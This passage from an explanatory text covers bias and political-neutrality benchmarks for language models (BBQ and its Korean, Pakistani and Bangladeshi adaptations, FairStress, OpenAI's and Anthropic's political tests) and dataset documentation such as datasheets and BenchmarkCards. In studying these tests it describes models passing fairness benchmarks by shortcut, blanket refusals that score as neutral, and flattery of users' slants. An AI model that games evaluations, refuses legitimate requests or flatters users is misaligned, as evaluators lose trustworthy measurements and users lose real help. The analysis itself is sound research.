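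The formula simplifies to the number of stereotyped answers minus the number that go against the stereotype, divided by the number of questions, which gives 10/100 for A and 6/100 for B. B's 27 answers that go against the stereotype cancel out most of its stereotyped ones.

Whether answers for and against the stereotype should cancel out depends on what one is worried about. B mostly guesses and leans only slightly towards the stereotype, so it is the less biased model if bias means a consistent lean. But B is worse for someone who might be called a thief without evidence, because it names a person without grounds 60 times, compared with 20 for A. Parrish and colleagues report both accuracy and bias, which is enough to reconstruct the table, but a developer who publishes only s_AMB hides this difference.

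When Parrish and colleagues tested models on their BBQ benchmark in 2021, none answered more than 67.5% of the ambiguous questions correctly, and up to 77% of a model's errors on them matched the stereotype. These questions give too little information to determine the answer, while disambiguated questions give enough. On disambiguated questions, models were up to 3.4 percentage points more accurate when the right answer agreed with the stereotype. Parrish and colleagues warned that a low bias score does not prove a model is unbiased, since most categories had only 25 templates and all of them concerned American stereotypes.

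### Low scores from poor models

Manduru and Domeniconi tested nine small language models, with between half a billion and five billion parameters, and all had BBQ bias scores within about 15 points of zero on a scale from −100 to 100. But some could hardly do the task. On ambiguous questions, the Qwen models had F1 scores, which measure correctness, of about 16 out of 100. Manduru and Domeniconi use the term "vacuous neutrality" for when a model looks unbiased because it guesses, always picks the same kind of answer or says "unknown" to everything.

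In questions about disability, one of the Qwen models named the disabled person about 154 times as often as the other person. This barely affects the bias score, because naming the disabled person counts as stereotyped when the question is who couldn't understand the discussion and as the opposite when it is who could, so the answers cancel out.

Two models from Microsoft's Phi family did well on both bias and correctness, so a model can have a low bias score and still answer correctly. The 15-point limit is also generous, since Model A would pass with a score of 10 even though it gives three stereotyped answers for every one that goes against the stereotype.

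### High scores from a single example

BBQ has become too easy for stronger models. In *One Example Is Enough to Pass Fairness Benchmarks*, Deng, Arif and colleagues (2026) tested the "base" form of Qwen 2.5 7B, which its developer had not yet trained to follow instructions. It answered 79.9% of BBQ correctly. Training it on a single BBQ question raised accuracy to 91.8%, on average across the eight questions they tried. Putting one solved example in the prompt, with no training, raised it to 99.0%. The developer's own version, after large-scale training on human feedback, scored 96.1%.

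Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to answer "not enough information" when the text doesn't single anyone out. BBQ rewards this rule in every category, whereas one question about one group is very unlikely to have removed the model's prejudices about age, religion and disability.

Noticing that evidence is missing is what the ambiguous questions are meant to test, so the rule isn't quite a hidden cue like option length. But following it doesn't show that a model is fair in general. A model that declines to guess which of two strangers is a thief might still write a less favorable reference for one of them, and BBQ wouldn't detect that. The shortcut also doesn't always work equally well. A single example in the prompt took Gemma 2 9B only to 68.6% and Mistral 7B to 54.8%, though training on one example took both above 96%.

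### What else the questions vary

A bias score can also reflect features of the questions that their writers did not intend to test. In *Statistical Bias in Bias Benchmark Design*, Powers, Baldini and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in BBQ's questions about race. Nearly two thousand of these questions concern African American subjects, and more than half of those are about men, but BBQ's original analysis did not treat gender as a factor. If a model associates crime with men of every race, some of that association will show up as bias against African Americans.

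BBQ's comparisons are also uneven. It pairs Roma people with only a few other ethnic groups, so if a model names the Roma person unusually often, it might be prejudiced against Roma or favourable to those few groups, and there is no way to tell which from the data. Powers and colleagues want benchmark makers to borrow from clinical trials by listing every factor that varies, reporting how many items cover each combination, and including a reference version that mentions no group. They show that the factors are mixed up, but don't calculate how much separating them would change BBQ's results. Their later paper, *Better Bias Benchmarking of Language Models via Multi-factor Analysis* (2025), develops the idea into a method that treats the subject of a question, its wording and the model as separate factors.

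The wording of a bias test seems to affect its results a great deal. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (Selvam, Dev and colleagues, 2022) raised this concern about older tests. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* (Tang, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found that superficial choices in building the prompt, unrelated to fairness, explained most of the variation in fairness scores. These choices could reverse a conclusion about a model and change the ranking of models. *Breaking the Benchmark* (2025) found that small changes to BBQ's questions altered the behaviour of leading models.

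Tang and colleagues propose replacing question-and-answer tests with conversations between several AI agents, which would be closer to how people use chatbots. Test designers would still need to decide what counts as fair behaviour in a conversation.

### Stereotypes in other countries

A translated version of BBQ keeps its American stereotypes. For example, BBQ includes the stereotype that poor people use drugs, but in South Korea the stereotypical drug user is rich. A model that had learned the Korean stereotype would name the richer person, and a translated BBQ would give it a better score because it counts that answer as going against the stereotype.

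For *KoBBQ*, Jin, Kim and colleagues (2023) sorted BBQ's templates into three categories. They removed those that made no sense in South Korea, such as one about Americans and guns. Where the stereotype existed but applied to different people, they changed the target group. They kept the rest but replaced details with local ones, such as changing Walmart to E-Mart, a Korean chain. They also wrote new templates, including one about the stereotype that people from Chungcheong, a region in the middle of the country, are slow.

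KoBBQ, a Korean adaptation of the bias benchmark BBQ, surveyed 100 South Koreans about each stereotype. It dropped a template if more than half said that the stereotype didn't exist, or if the answers didn't point clearly enough to one group. BBQ had relied on published sources, which can prove that somebody has reported a stereotype but not that it is common. The final version of KoBBQ has 268 templates, and models behaved differently on it than on a machine translation of BBQ.

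*PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) adapts BBQ to Pakistan. In English, GPT-4.1 correctly answered 88% of the questions taken directly from BBQ, but only 49% of the new ones on topics such as region and formal speech. Local prejudice may explain part of this gap. But the prompt told models "You are a Pakistani person", which could have led them to imitate how a Pakistani might answer, and the questions about formality used Urdu in Latin letters.

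The newest adaptation, *BanglaBBQ* (Gomes, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), is for Bangladesh. The team judged that only 76 of the 343 templates in BBQ's released files needed nothing more than translation. They modified 64 and removed 203, including 20 of the 25 about religion. One BBQ template linked beards with poverty, but in Bangladesh a beard can be a sign of faith. The team added 466 templates on subjects such as divorce, religious schooling and mental illness, and kept the 372 that Bangladeshi annotators recognised as common stereotypes.

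They ran four models on 360 of these, in English and in Bangla:

| Model | s_AMB in English | s_AMB in Bangla |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.475 | 0.399 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.425 | 0.336 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.293 | 0.210 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.146 | 0.218 |

In English, GPT-4.1-mini's results imply roughly 55 stereotyped answers per 100 ambiguous questions, 8 against the stereotype and 37 "unknown". Gemini gave about 17 stereotyped answers and 3 against. When the text made the answer clear, both models were right more than 99% of the time in English, even when the answer contradicted the stereotype.

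All four models also showed more bias on the templates that annotators had accepted than on those they had rejected. This suggests that the accepted templates measure something real, although the two sets cover different mixtures of subjects. The annotators were three university students, and the team chose the rule for combining their votes after running the first models. Under other rules, the differences were in the same direction but less certain.

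The exact scores are less reliable, partly because they change with the wording of the prompt. With three wordings, GPT-4.1-mini's English score ranged from 0.264 to 0.475. In Bangla, Qwen3-8B was the least biased of three models with one wording and the most biased with another, although some of those runs also used different software. The comparison between languages also depends partly on how "unknown" is translated. In a pilot, Qwen3-4B almost never chose a literal Bangla translation, so the team tried other phrases and picked "not enough information", which came closest to the rate for "unknown" in English. In the main test, Qwen3-4B still gave that answer to only 7% of the ambiguous questions in Bangla, compared with 17% in English.

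Adaptation also leaves gaps. Gomes and colleagues removed all the templates about sexual orientation because they thought the communities concerned should help validate new ones. As a result, BanglaBBQ does not measure how a model treats gay people in Bangladesh.

### Equal treatment under pressure

BBQ tests whether a model draws conclusions without enough evidence. Employers and banks that use AI to compare applicants have a different worry, whether it would have chosen the same person if their identity had been different. *FairStress*, which the research institute Ai2 (2026) released in October, tests this and then measures whether persuasion changes the model's choice.

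The benchmark has 300 scenarios in which a model must choose between two people, for example for an engineering job or the last dose of a scarce medicine. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger, while in others the two have strengths that are hard to compare. The benchmark swaps the candidates' identities and varies how openly it reveals them, from a name to an explicit label. It then adds an argument, such as a claim that a senior leader prefers candidate B. These combinations produce more than 13 million test cases, so Ai2 also offers a selection of 50,000.

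Without information about identity, models chose evenly between comparable candidates and picked the stronger one at nearly the same rate across equivalent versions. They behaved less evenly as the identities became more explicit. The same argument could also be more persuasive when it favoured one group than when it favoured another, which a test that looked only at the first choice would miss.

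Ai2 openly states that its standard is "symmetric fairness", meaning that a model should apply the same criteria and resist pressure equally whichever group benefits. It adds that someone who cares about equity might consider past discrimination relevant and favour the minority candidate when everything else is equal.

The two views conflict over one of the benchmark's own arguments, that people from B's group have historically been overlooked. This is true of some groups and false of others. A model that gives the argument more weight when it is true fails the symmetry test, even though it is usually good to take true statements into account. Ai2 can reply that the argument shouldn't outweigh clearly better qualifications, whether or not it is true. That reply is convincing for scenarios where one candidate is stronger, but much less so for those where the candidates are close.

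*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) tests whether models recognise when they should treat groups differently. The US military draft, for example, applies to men and not to women, so a model that gives both the same answer about it is wrong. The paper introduces 16,000 questions in eight scenarios, and separates those that depend on facts from those that depend on values. Its results for ten models suggest that existing methods for reducing bias can make models worse at recognising these differences. A developer who trains a model never to distinguish between groups may therefore raise its score on one fairness test and lower it on another.

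### OpenAI's test of political bias

Adding context can't settle a political question, but OpenAI still tried to define acceptable answers in a test it published in October 2025. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, most of which come from the platforms of the main US parties. Each topic has five versions: neutral, mildly liberal, mildly conservative, emotionally charged liberal and emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the charged liberal version refers to "racist border militarization" and the charged conservative version to a country "being invaded".

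Another model, GPT-5 thinking, grades each answer from 0 to 1, where lower is better. It looks for five faults:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint;
- amplifying the user's political slant;
- giving political opinions as the model's own;
- covering only one side when the user hasn't asked for that;
- refusing to answer without a good reason.

The worst bias scores among OpenAI's older models were 0.138 (o3) and 0.107 (GPT-4o), and its GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced more, and charged liberal questions produced the most. The models may lean left, or the charged liberal questions may be more provocative than the conservative ones, since it is hard to check whether two insults from opposite sides are equally strong.

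OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT answers show signs of political bias. Because that total includes answers about things like recipes and computer code, the rate among political answers could be much higher. If one answer in a hundred were political, for example, nearly 1% of political answers could show signs of bias.

The test takes its standard of objectivity from the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI wrote reference answers to illustrate this standard, and even these don't score zero, so the test measures distance from an ideal that the company itself didn't reach. The scores can still be useful for comparing two versions of ChatGPT, but expecting a score of zero would be unreasonable.

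### Anthropic's paired prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test that gives a model two requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as arguing for the Democratic and the Republican health policy, and compares the responses. This method doesn't require defining a neutral answer. The test has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, with tasks ranging from essays to jokes.

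Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses mainly for even-handedness, checking whether both requests received similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also recorded how often a model acknowledged opposing views and how often it refused. Without the refusal measure, a model that refused every request might seem perfectly fair, the political version of vacuous neutrality.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, followed by Grok 4 (96%), Claude Opus 4.1 (95%), Claude Sonnet 4.5 (94%), GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%). Anthropic considers the top four roughly equal. The gap between them and GPT-5 is hard to interpret. The Claude models ran with a system prompt (instructions the model sees before every conversation) that told them to be even-handed, and GPT-5 ran without one, but so did Gemini, which scored highest.

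Anthropic used its own model to grade its competitors' models, which invites suspicion. It published the test so that others could repeat it, and also had GPT-5 grade part of the results. The two graders agreed on even-handedness for 92% of the pairs they both judged, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. Because the two models may miss the same biases, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

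According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the graders disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Whether such a pair is even-handed depends on whether fairness is judged by the tone of an answer or the help it gives.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests would also rate some models differently. A model that flatters every user and writes equally furious essays for the left and the right could do very well on Anthropic's main measure, because the two responses match. OpenAI's grader scores each response separately and could mark both down for amplifying the user's slant.

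Researchers can also ask users to judge bias. Harrison (2025) reports on a study by the political economist Andrew Hall and two coauthors, in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning bias in popular models' answers on contentious topics. Agreement across parties makes it less likely that the perception was just partisan irritation. Prompting could move many of the models towards a stance that more users trusted. But users' trust doesn't establish accuracy, because an answer that everybody likes may leave out an unwelcome fact.

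### US rules on ideological neutrality

The US government now requires the AI it buys to be politically neutral. President Trump signed the executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* in July 2025, and Fortune (2025) described Anthropic's test as a response to a political climate in which the administration was campaigning against "woke AI".

The order sets two principles for language models that federal agencies buy: truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. Under the second, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget told agencies to put these principles into their contracts and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing procedures. Vendors can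 offer documents such as system prompts and evaluation results as evidence that they comply.

Benchmarks are poorly suited to testing compliance with this rule, because they measure what a model does and the ban concerns what its developers intended. A model might lean left because of the text it learned from, even if nobody wanted it to. A bad score would therefore justify further questions but wouldn't prove a breach.

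The order's idea of neutrality is also disputable. Its example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity, and inclusion", and it gives no example from the right. A supporter could answer that the operative words cover any partisan judgement. But someone who thinks past discrimination is relevant to a hiring decision will not see excluding that view as neutral, just as they would not accept FairStress's symmetry as the only kind of fairness.

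### Whether even-handedness is a workable standard

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible—But Here Is How to Approximate It* (2025), Fisher, Appel and colleagues define neutrality as the absence of bias. They argue that no AI system can achieve it, because people disagree about what is neutral and because bias can enter through the training data, the algorithm and users' interactions with the model. They also doubt that complete neutrality would always be desirable. But they follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and think developers should still aim for some of it so that AI systems don't manipulate their users.

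One paper proposes eight techniques for dealing with political bias, at three levels. In a single answer, a model can decline to engage or set out the range of reasonable views. At the level of the whole system, it can disclose its leanings. At the level of society, many models can have different leanings, so that no single one has to be neutral. Each technique has drawbacks. Refusing is safe but unhelpful, and listing reasonable views requires someone to decide which views are reasonable. If models have different leanings, people might end up using whichever one agrees with them.

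This is close to the defence of value-free science as an ideal that one can approach without reaching. But to tell whether a model is getting closer to neutrality, one needs some idea of what counts as neutral, and people disagree about that.

Testing for even-handedness partly avoids the problem of locating the political centre. If a model writes three careful paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, people who disagree about healthcare can still agree that both requests deserved the same effort. The standard also gives developers a specific fault to fix, and it serves Anthropic's stated aim of letting users form their own judgements.

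Comparing responses to paired prompts works less well when the evidence is lopsided. If a pair asks for one essay arguing that vaccines cause autism and another arguing that they don't, a model could provide equally strong evidence for both only by inventing or withholding some. Anthropic lists factual accuracy among its aims for Claude, but the grader still checks for similar strength of evidence. The makers therefore have to keep settled questions out of the pairs, although which questions are settled is sometimes politically disputed.

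Using pairs also limits each topic to two sides, which suits American party politics better than a country with six parties in parliament and leaves out Americans who reject both platforms. Anthropic says that it concentrated on US politics and counted every pair equally, regardless of how much the public cares about the topic. It also says that there is no agreed definition of political bias. Its test can support the claim that a model gives similar help to both sides on 150 mostly American topics, but not the broader claim that the model is politically neutral.

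## Documentation of datasets and benchmarks

Anthropic stated the limits of its political test, so readers can judge how widely its results apply. Many benchmark makers disclose much less. Kraft and colleagues found that they often disclose nothing about who their annotators were. Since 2018, researchers have proposed several standard documents for recording how a dataset was made and what it should be used for.

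### Datasheets

Manufacturers of electronic components publish a datasheet with each part, giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed that dataset creators do the same. Their template has about 50 questions in seven groups, which roughly follow the life of a dataset:

- motivation: why the creators made the dataset, who they were and who paid;
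- composition: what the items and labels are, whether the items are a sample of something larger, which groups of people appear and what errors the creators know about;
- collection: how, when and by whom, what the workers earned, and whether the people in the data knew and consented;
- preprocessing, cleaning and labelling: what the creators changed, and whether they kept the raw data;
- uses: what people have done with the dataset and what they should not do with it;
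- distribution: the licence and any legal restrictions;
- maintenance: who corrects errors, and what happens to old versions.

Dataset creators should read all the datasheet questions before collecting any data, because asking for consent afterwards is hard. Gebru and colleagues tested early versions of the questions with product teams at two large American technology companies. The teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. They also reworded questions that invited yes-or-no answers.

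A datasheet should make creators think about their decisions and help other people choose a suitable dataset. Gebru and colleagues do not claim that it proves what a dataset contains or that the dataset has construct validity, though they note that a datasheet filled in honestly may show that validity is lacking.

### A datasheet for the quiz

Suppose the makers of the 100-question general-knowledge quiz fill in a short datasheet, and do so honestly:

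| Stage | The team's answer |
|---|---|
| Motivation | To find out which AI system has the best general knowledge. Our employer paid. |
| Composition | 100 questions: 40 on science, 30 on history, 20 on geography, 10 on the arts. 60 concern the United States. One correct answer each. No known errors. |
| Collection | We copied the questions from American quiz books on the office shelf. They are not a random sample. |
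| Labelling | We used the books' answers. One American colleague checked them. |
| Uses | Comparing chatbots. Not suitable for testing knowledge of any one country. |
| Distribution | Free to download. We have not asked the publishers for permission. |
| Maintenance | Nobody is responsible for corrections. |

A buyer in Nairobi who reads the documentation for a quiz benchmark can see that the quiz mostly tests what Americans know and that one American approved the answers. While writing the documentation, the team may also notice that it has a copyright problem and that nobody will fix a wrong label.

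But the table omits several designer choices that affect the result. The datasheet questions don't cover scoring, because Gebru and colleagues wrote them for datasets in general, many of which have no metric. So a reader can't learn that "seven" scores nothing if the label is "7", or that every question counts equally, a rule that System A's first place depends on.

"No known errors" is true but not very informative, because people can disclose only the problems they have found and the choices they noticed making. The colleague who checked the answers learned at school that there are seven continents, so they didn't notice that the label was a choice. The team also wouldn't know if the longest option were usually correct unless it had run a test for hidden cues, the results of which could be reported in the template.

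The answer about motivation also doesn't define "general knowledge". A team can answer the template's question about purpose without saying what the quiz measures.

### Data statements

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a document for language data that focuses on people, so that readers could judge whether results from one population were likely to hold for another. They cite two surveys of conference papers in which between 33% and 81% of the papers did not even name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

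A data statement specifies the language variety, for example English as spoken in Palo Alto. It then describes the speakers, who produced the text, and the annotators separately, giving each group's age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It also covers how the curators chose the texts, when and where people produced them, and for what audience.

The full version belongs in the paper that introduces the dataset. Anyone who later uses the dataset should include a summary of 60 to 100 words and point to the full version. This makes sense for benchmarks because far more people read papers that report a score than the paper that introduced the test.

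One of Bender and Friedman's examples is a set of labels for about 19,000 tweets that researchers made to study hate speech detection. The researchers took their first search terms from feminist Facebook groups and chose some expert annotators for their attitudes to feminism. Sap and colleagues' results suggest that such attitudes affect what people call offensive, so users of the labels need to know how the researchers chose these annotators. Readers may disagree about whether the choice slanted the labels or brought in people who knew the subject well, but they can see whose judgement the labels record.

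Describing people can conflict with protecting their privacy. If a dataset has three annotators, their ages, ethnicities and native languages may be enough to identify them. Bender and Friedman suggest asking for permission and giving ranges instead of exact values.

The original data statement format had nine parts. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) sets out the third version, which has 17. The additions include limitations, ethical review, distribution and maintenance, so data statements now contain much of the same information as datasheets.

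### Documents for benchmarks

A benchmark also needs a description of its scoring. *BenchmarkCards* (Sokol, Daly and colleagues, 2024) adds this to a template that otherwise resembles a short datasheet. The template has fields for the metric, the exact calculation, the meaning of high and low scores, the results of well-known models, and uses that would misrepresent the benchmark. If the quiz team filled in the calculation field, readers would learn that all questions count equally.

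Sokol and colleagues showed sample cards to ten people who evaluate models, most of them doctoral students. The participants liked the format but wanted to see an actual test item, which the template didn't include. The omission seems serious, because a reader might learn more from a single question about continents than from a paragraph about domains and data formats.

The researchers also had a language model, GPT-4o mini, draft 100 cards from published papers, and asked the benchmarks' authors to check them. Of the 25 who replied, 10 said everything was correct or needed only minor clarification. The others presumably wanted larger corrections, but most of the authors approved of the idea.

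The paper's own card for BBQ is tidy but misleading. It defines the bias score as the percentage of answers other than "unknown" that fit a stereotype. By that definition, a model whose answers naming a person fit and contradict the stereotype equally often scores 50%, but BBQ's formula gives it 0. The card also leaves out the adjustment for accuracy on ambiguous questions. Model A in the earlier example, with 15 answers that fit the stereotype and 5 against, would score 75% by the card's definition and 0.10 by BBQ's formula. The card lists "Deploying models without addressing biases" as a use to avoid, but that isn't a use of BBQ. It would have been more helpful to repeat Parrish and colleagues' warning that a low score does not prove a model unbiased.

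Even a correct card describes the benchmark, not how a particular tester ran it. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) therefore proposes "Fairness Cards" for the evaluation itself. Testers would report the family of prompts they used, how much results varied between runs, and how often the model refused to answer. Because the wording of prompts can reverse a bias test's conclusion, this information may matter as much as anything in the benchmark's documents.

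### Croissant

People write datasheets and cards for other people, and a program can't easily compare thousands of them. In 2024 the engineering consortium MLCommons released Croissant, a standard file format for describing datasets to software. It builds on schema.org, a vocabulary that websites use to describe their contents to search engines. A Croissant file records the dataset's name, creators and licence, lists its files, and describes how the data in them are organized, so a program can load the dataset without anyone writing new code.

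An extension adds fields for responsible AI, where creators can describe how they collected and labelled the data, who the annotators were, what personal information the data contain, and which biases and limitations they know about. In principle, a researcher could search for every benchmark with annotators from Kenya.

Software can check that the field for known biases contains text, but it can't easily assess the text's quality, so the quiz team could enter "none known" and pass the check. Sokol and colleagues also point out that Croissant describes datasets, whereas a benchmark needs further information about its methods and metrics.

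### Scoring the benchmarks themselves

In their 2024 paper *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues rated 24 benchmarks on 46 criteria, which they drew from the literature and from interviews with more than 20 policymakers, developers, researchers and users. At least two team members independently examined each benchmark's paper, website and code, then agreed on scores. A benchmark got 15 points for fully meeting a criterion, 10 for partly meeting it, 5 for mentioning it without meeting it, and 0 otherwise. The team considered an average of 10 reasonably good.

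| Stage | Examples of criteria | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Definition of the tested ability; help from experts | 10.7 |
| Implementation | Available code; a script to repeat the results | 6.1 |
| Documentation | Limitations; data collection; licence | 10.1 |
| Maintenance | A contact person; a channel for feedback | 9.7 |

Implementation was the weakest stage. Seventeen of the 24 benchmarks had no easy script for repeating their published results, and four more had one for only some of the results. Fourteen had neither repeated runs of the same model nor any other estimate of the uncertainty in its score. MMLU had the lowest overall score, 5.5, while GPQA scored 11.0. Developers reported results on both when they introduced new models, without mentioning the difference in quality.

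These scores are more useful as a checklist of omissions than as a ranking. All criteria count equally, so listing a contact person adds as much to the score as defining the tested ability, and a developer could raise the score by meeting the easy criteria. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a benchmark improved in this way would still be better than before.

They also say that judging construct validity would require experts in each field and was beyond their scope. The scores also don't measure whether the labels are right. MMLU's developers could have raised its score considerably by adding scripts and instructions, without correcting any of the errors that Gema and colleagues found.

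The published figures describe the benchmarks as they were in 2024. Reuel and colleagues set up a website for assessing new benchmarks and correcting old scores. Developers can also use it to dispute a rating.

### What dataset creators leave out

Datasheets are well known among researchers. According to *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025), the papers that introduced datasheets and model cards, which are similar documents for trained models, have each received more than 2,000 citations. But many people who publish datasets skip the harder questions.

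In *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories*, Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin (2025) examined 100 popular datasets, 25 from each of four public repositories. They turned the datasheet questions into a list of facts and checked whether each fact appeared on the dataset's download page. The paper first appeared at a 2023 conference, so its data are older than its date suggests.

| Information | Datasets that gave it (of 100) |
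|---|---|
| Tasks people have used the dataset for | 95 |
| Purpose of the dataset | 57 |
| How the creators sampled, cleaned or labelled the data | 39 |
| Who did that work | 11 |
| Offensive content or biases | 3 |
| Uses to avoid | 2 |
| Other ways the creators could have sampled, cleaned or labelled | 2 |

The last row is the most relevant to neutrality. Creators often described what they did but hardly ever the alternatives, so a reader would have trouble seeing that they had made choices. The study checked only whether information was present, not whether it was correct. Some of the missing information may have been in research papers but not on the download page.

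The repositories' own forms made a large difference to what was documented. Every dataset on Kaggle and OpenML came with basic statistics, which those sites display by default, while none of those on Hugging Face did. But 11 of the 25 Hugging Face datasets, compared with none of the 75 elsewhere, gave some indication of who had processed or labelled the data, because Hugging Face's template has tags for this.

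A larger study of Hugging Face, *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024), analysed all 24,065 datasets on the site in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a description with any text in it, but these accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets with descriptions, 86 had all five sections of the recommended template filled in, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1% of the text.

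The pattern seems to have lasted. *AdaQE-CG* (2026), a paper on generating such documents automatically, examined a newer collection and found that dataset cards covered technical details well but privacy, legal matters and limitations poorly. Developers also don't always say which datasets they used, and without that information a good datasheet is of little help. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) examined records for about 98,000 models on Hugging Face and found dataset information in 39% of them. The share was 65% for models whose records referred to a paper and 35% for the rest.

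Conferences can require more documentation than websites do. In 2025, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring a Croissant file for new datasets submitted to its datasets and benchmarks track. This should reduce the number of datasets with no description at all. The results from Hugging Face suggest that it will improve the sections on bias less, since people often write little in them even when they complete the form.

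### Whether documentation changes what people do

Yang, Liang and Zou found that well-documented datasets get more downloads, but this doesn't show that documentation attracts users, because creators may document a dataset more carefully when it is already popular. The researchers also trained a language model to predict downloads from the text of a dataset's description. Deleting the instructions for use lowered the prediction by 1.85%, but this doesn't show that people would download the dataset less.

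In an experiment reported in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, Boyd (2020) asked 23 machine-learning engineers to plan a face-recognition system for a chain of jewellery shops that wanted to spot repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". She gave them all 171 photographs of faces, chosen so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven engineers, picked at random, also received a datasheet.

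The engineers explored the materials for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud. Boyd then interviewed them, starting with their plans and asking directly about ethical problems only at the end. This let her distinguish engineers who had noticed a problem unprompted from those who thought of one only when asked.

Engineers with a datasheet noticed ethical problems earlier and more often, and relied on it heavily to understand them. This is good evidence that a datasheet can draw attention to a skewed dataset, but the conditions were favourable. Boyd's datasheet stated that the source of the pictures was heavily male and white, and judging by Rondina and colleagues' results, few real datasheets would do this. The sessions also took place in July 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, when many people were already thinking about race and policing.

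The engineers were examining training data, not a benchmark. Someone choosing a benchmark usually wants a score that others will recognise, and may use MMLU because every competitor does, regardless of its documentation. A comparable experiment would give buyers the same leaderboard with and without a benchmark card to test whether they chose different models.

### Law and official guidance

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this a legal duty for companies that provide high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. It covers the data they use for training, validation and testing. Companies must examine this data for biases that are likely to harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take suitable measures against those biases. They must also identify gaps in the data and state their assumptions about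 what the data should measure.

The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. They must also reflect the place and setting where people will use the system. As in the Pittsburgh example, the law judges data against a purpose and does not demand neutrality in general. Under strict conditions, companies may process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, if they need it to detect and correct bias.

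The duty falls on the company that sells the system. The makers of a public benchmark have no obligation under Article 10 just for publishing it, but a company that uses the benchmark as testing data would need to know how they made it. The Act's requirements for most high-risk systems were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

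American guidance is voluntary. In January 2026 NIST published draft practices for automated benchmark evaluations of language models. They are written for testers and cover choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and reporting the results with their uncertainty. A tester who followed them all could still not know who labelled the questions, because only the benchmark's makers can supply that information.

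### Objections to documentation

The most common complaint is that documentation takes too much work. Gebru and colleagues accept that it always takes time, and add that honest answers may expose an organisation to legal risk. The quiz team's answer about copyright is an example. But Gebru and colleagues also argue that a datasheet saves creators from answering the same questions repeatedly, and that teams can shorten it to fit their existing procedures.

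Language models could do some of the writing, and *MetaGAI* (2026) benchmarks how well they produce such documents. Gebru and colleagues oppose automating the process, since its main purpose is to make creators reflect. The errors in Sokol and colleagues' drafts are another reason for caution. Software could reasonably fill in the number of items, the file formats and the licence, while the creators explain their own decisions, such as why they chose those quiz books, because no program can recover those reasons from a finished dataset.

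Creators also often write the documentation after the dataset is finished, when it is too late to change anything. Even Bender and Friedman wrote their model examples after the datasets were built, in conversation with the curators, and Gebru and colleagues illustrated their template with two existing datasets. Late documentation can still help users. Bender and Friedman argue that stating explicitly that some information is unavailable is more informative than saying nothing.

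Small details of how a dataset was built are easy to lose. Paullada and colleagues link the difficulty of rebuilding ImageNet to the field's lack of rigorous documentation. In Recht and colleagues' rebuilt version, scores depended heavily on how many workers had to approve a picture. A team is more likely to record a rule like that if it keeps notes as it works.

A third worry is that teams will treat the form as a formality. *Right the docs* (2023), a paper on voice datasets, cites research at Microsoft that found documentation practices "largely ad-hoc and myopic". *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that no training dataset should enter an organisation's registry without a datasheet. This rule would produce more datasheets, but not necessarily better ones. More specific questions would probably help more. If a form asks whether the labels contain errors, a team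 can answer "none known". The form could instead require the team to have an outsider check 50 labels and report how many were wrong.

Documenting a bias does not remove it, as *Right the docs* states. Gebru and colleagues agree that datasheets are not a complete solution, because creators cannot foresee every use and may lack the demographic information needed to find a bias. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) discusses the practice under the heading "Living with bias by documenting it" and reports a proposal to document the whole process of producing data, including labellers' hard and insecure work, which a description of the finished dataset can easily leave out.

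For a benchmark, however, disclosure can correct what people claim from the results even if the data stay the same. If a quiz is mostly about the United States, a top score doesn't show that System A has the best general knowledge. The accurate claim is that System A answered 71 of 100 questions from American quiz books, and a buyer can decide whether that matters. But people in Kenya who want to know which system knows most about their country still need somebody to write questions about it.

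## Stating a benchmark's scope and values, and adding other assessments

Teams often write a datasheet too late for it to affect which items they choose. Raji and colleagues want benchmark makers to settle the scope first and limit it to a concrete task in a stated setting. They think researchers should use other methods to answer broader questions about what a system can do.

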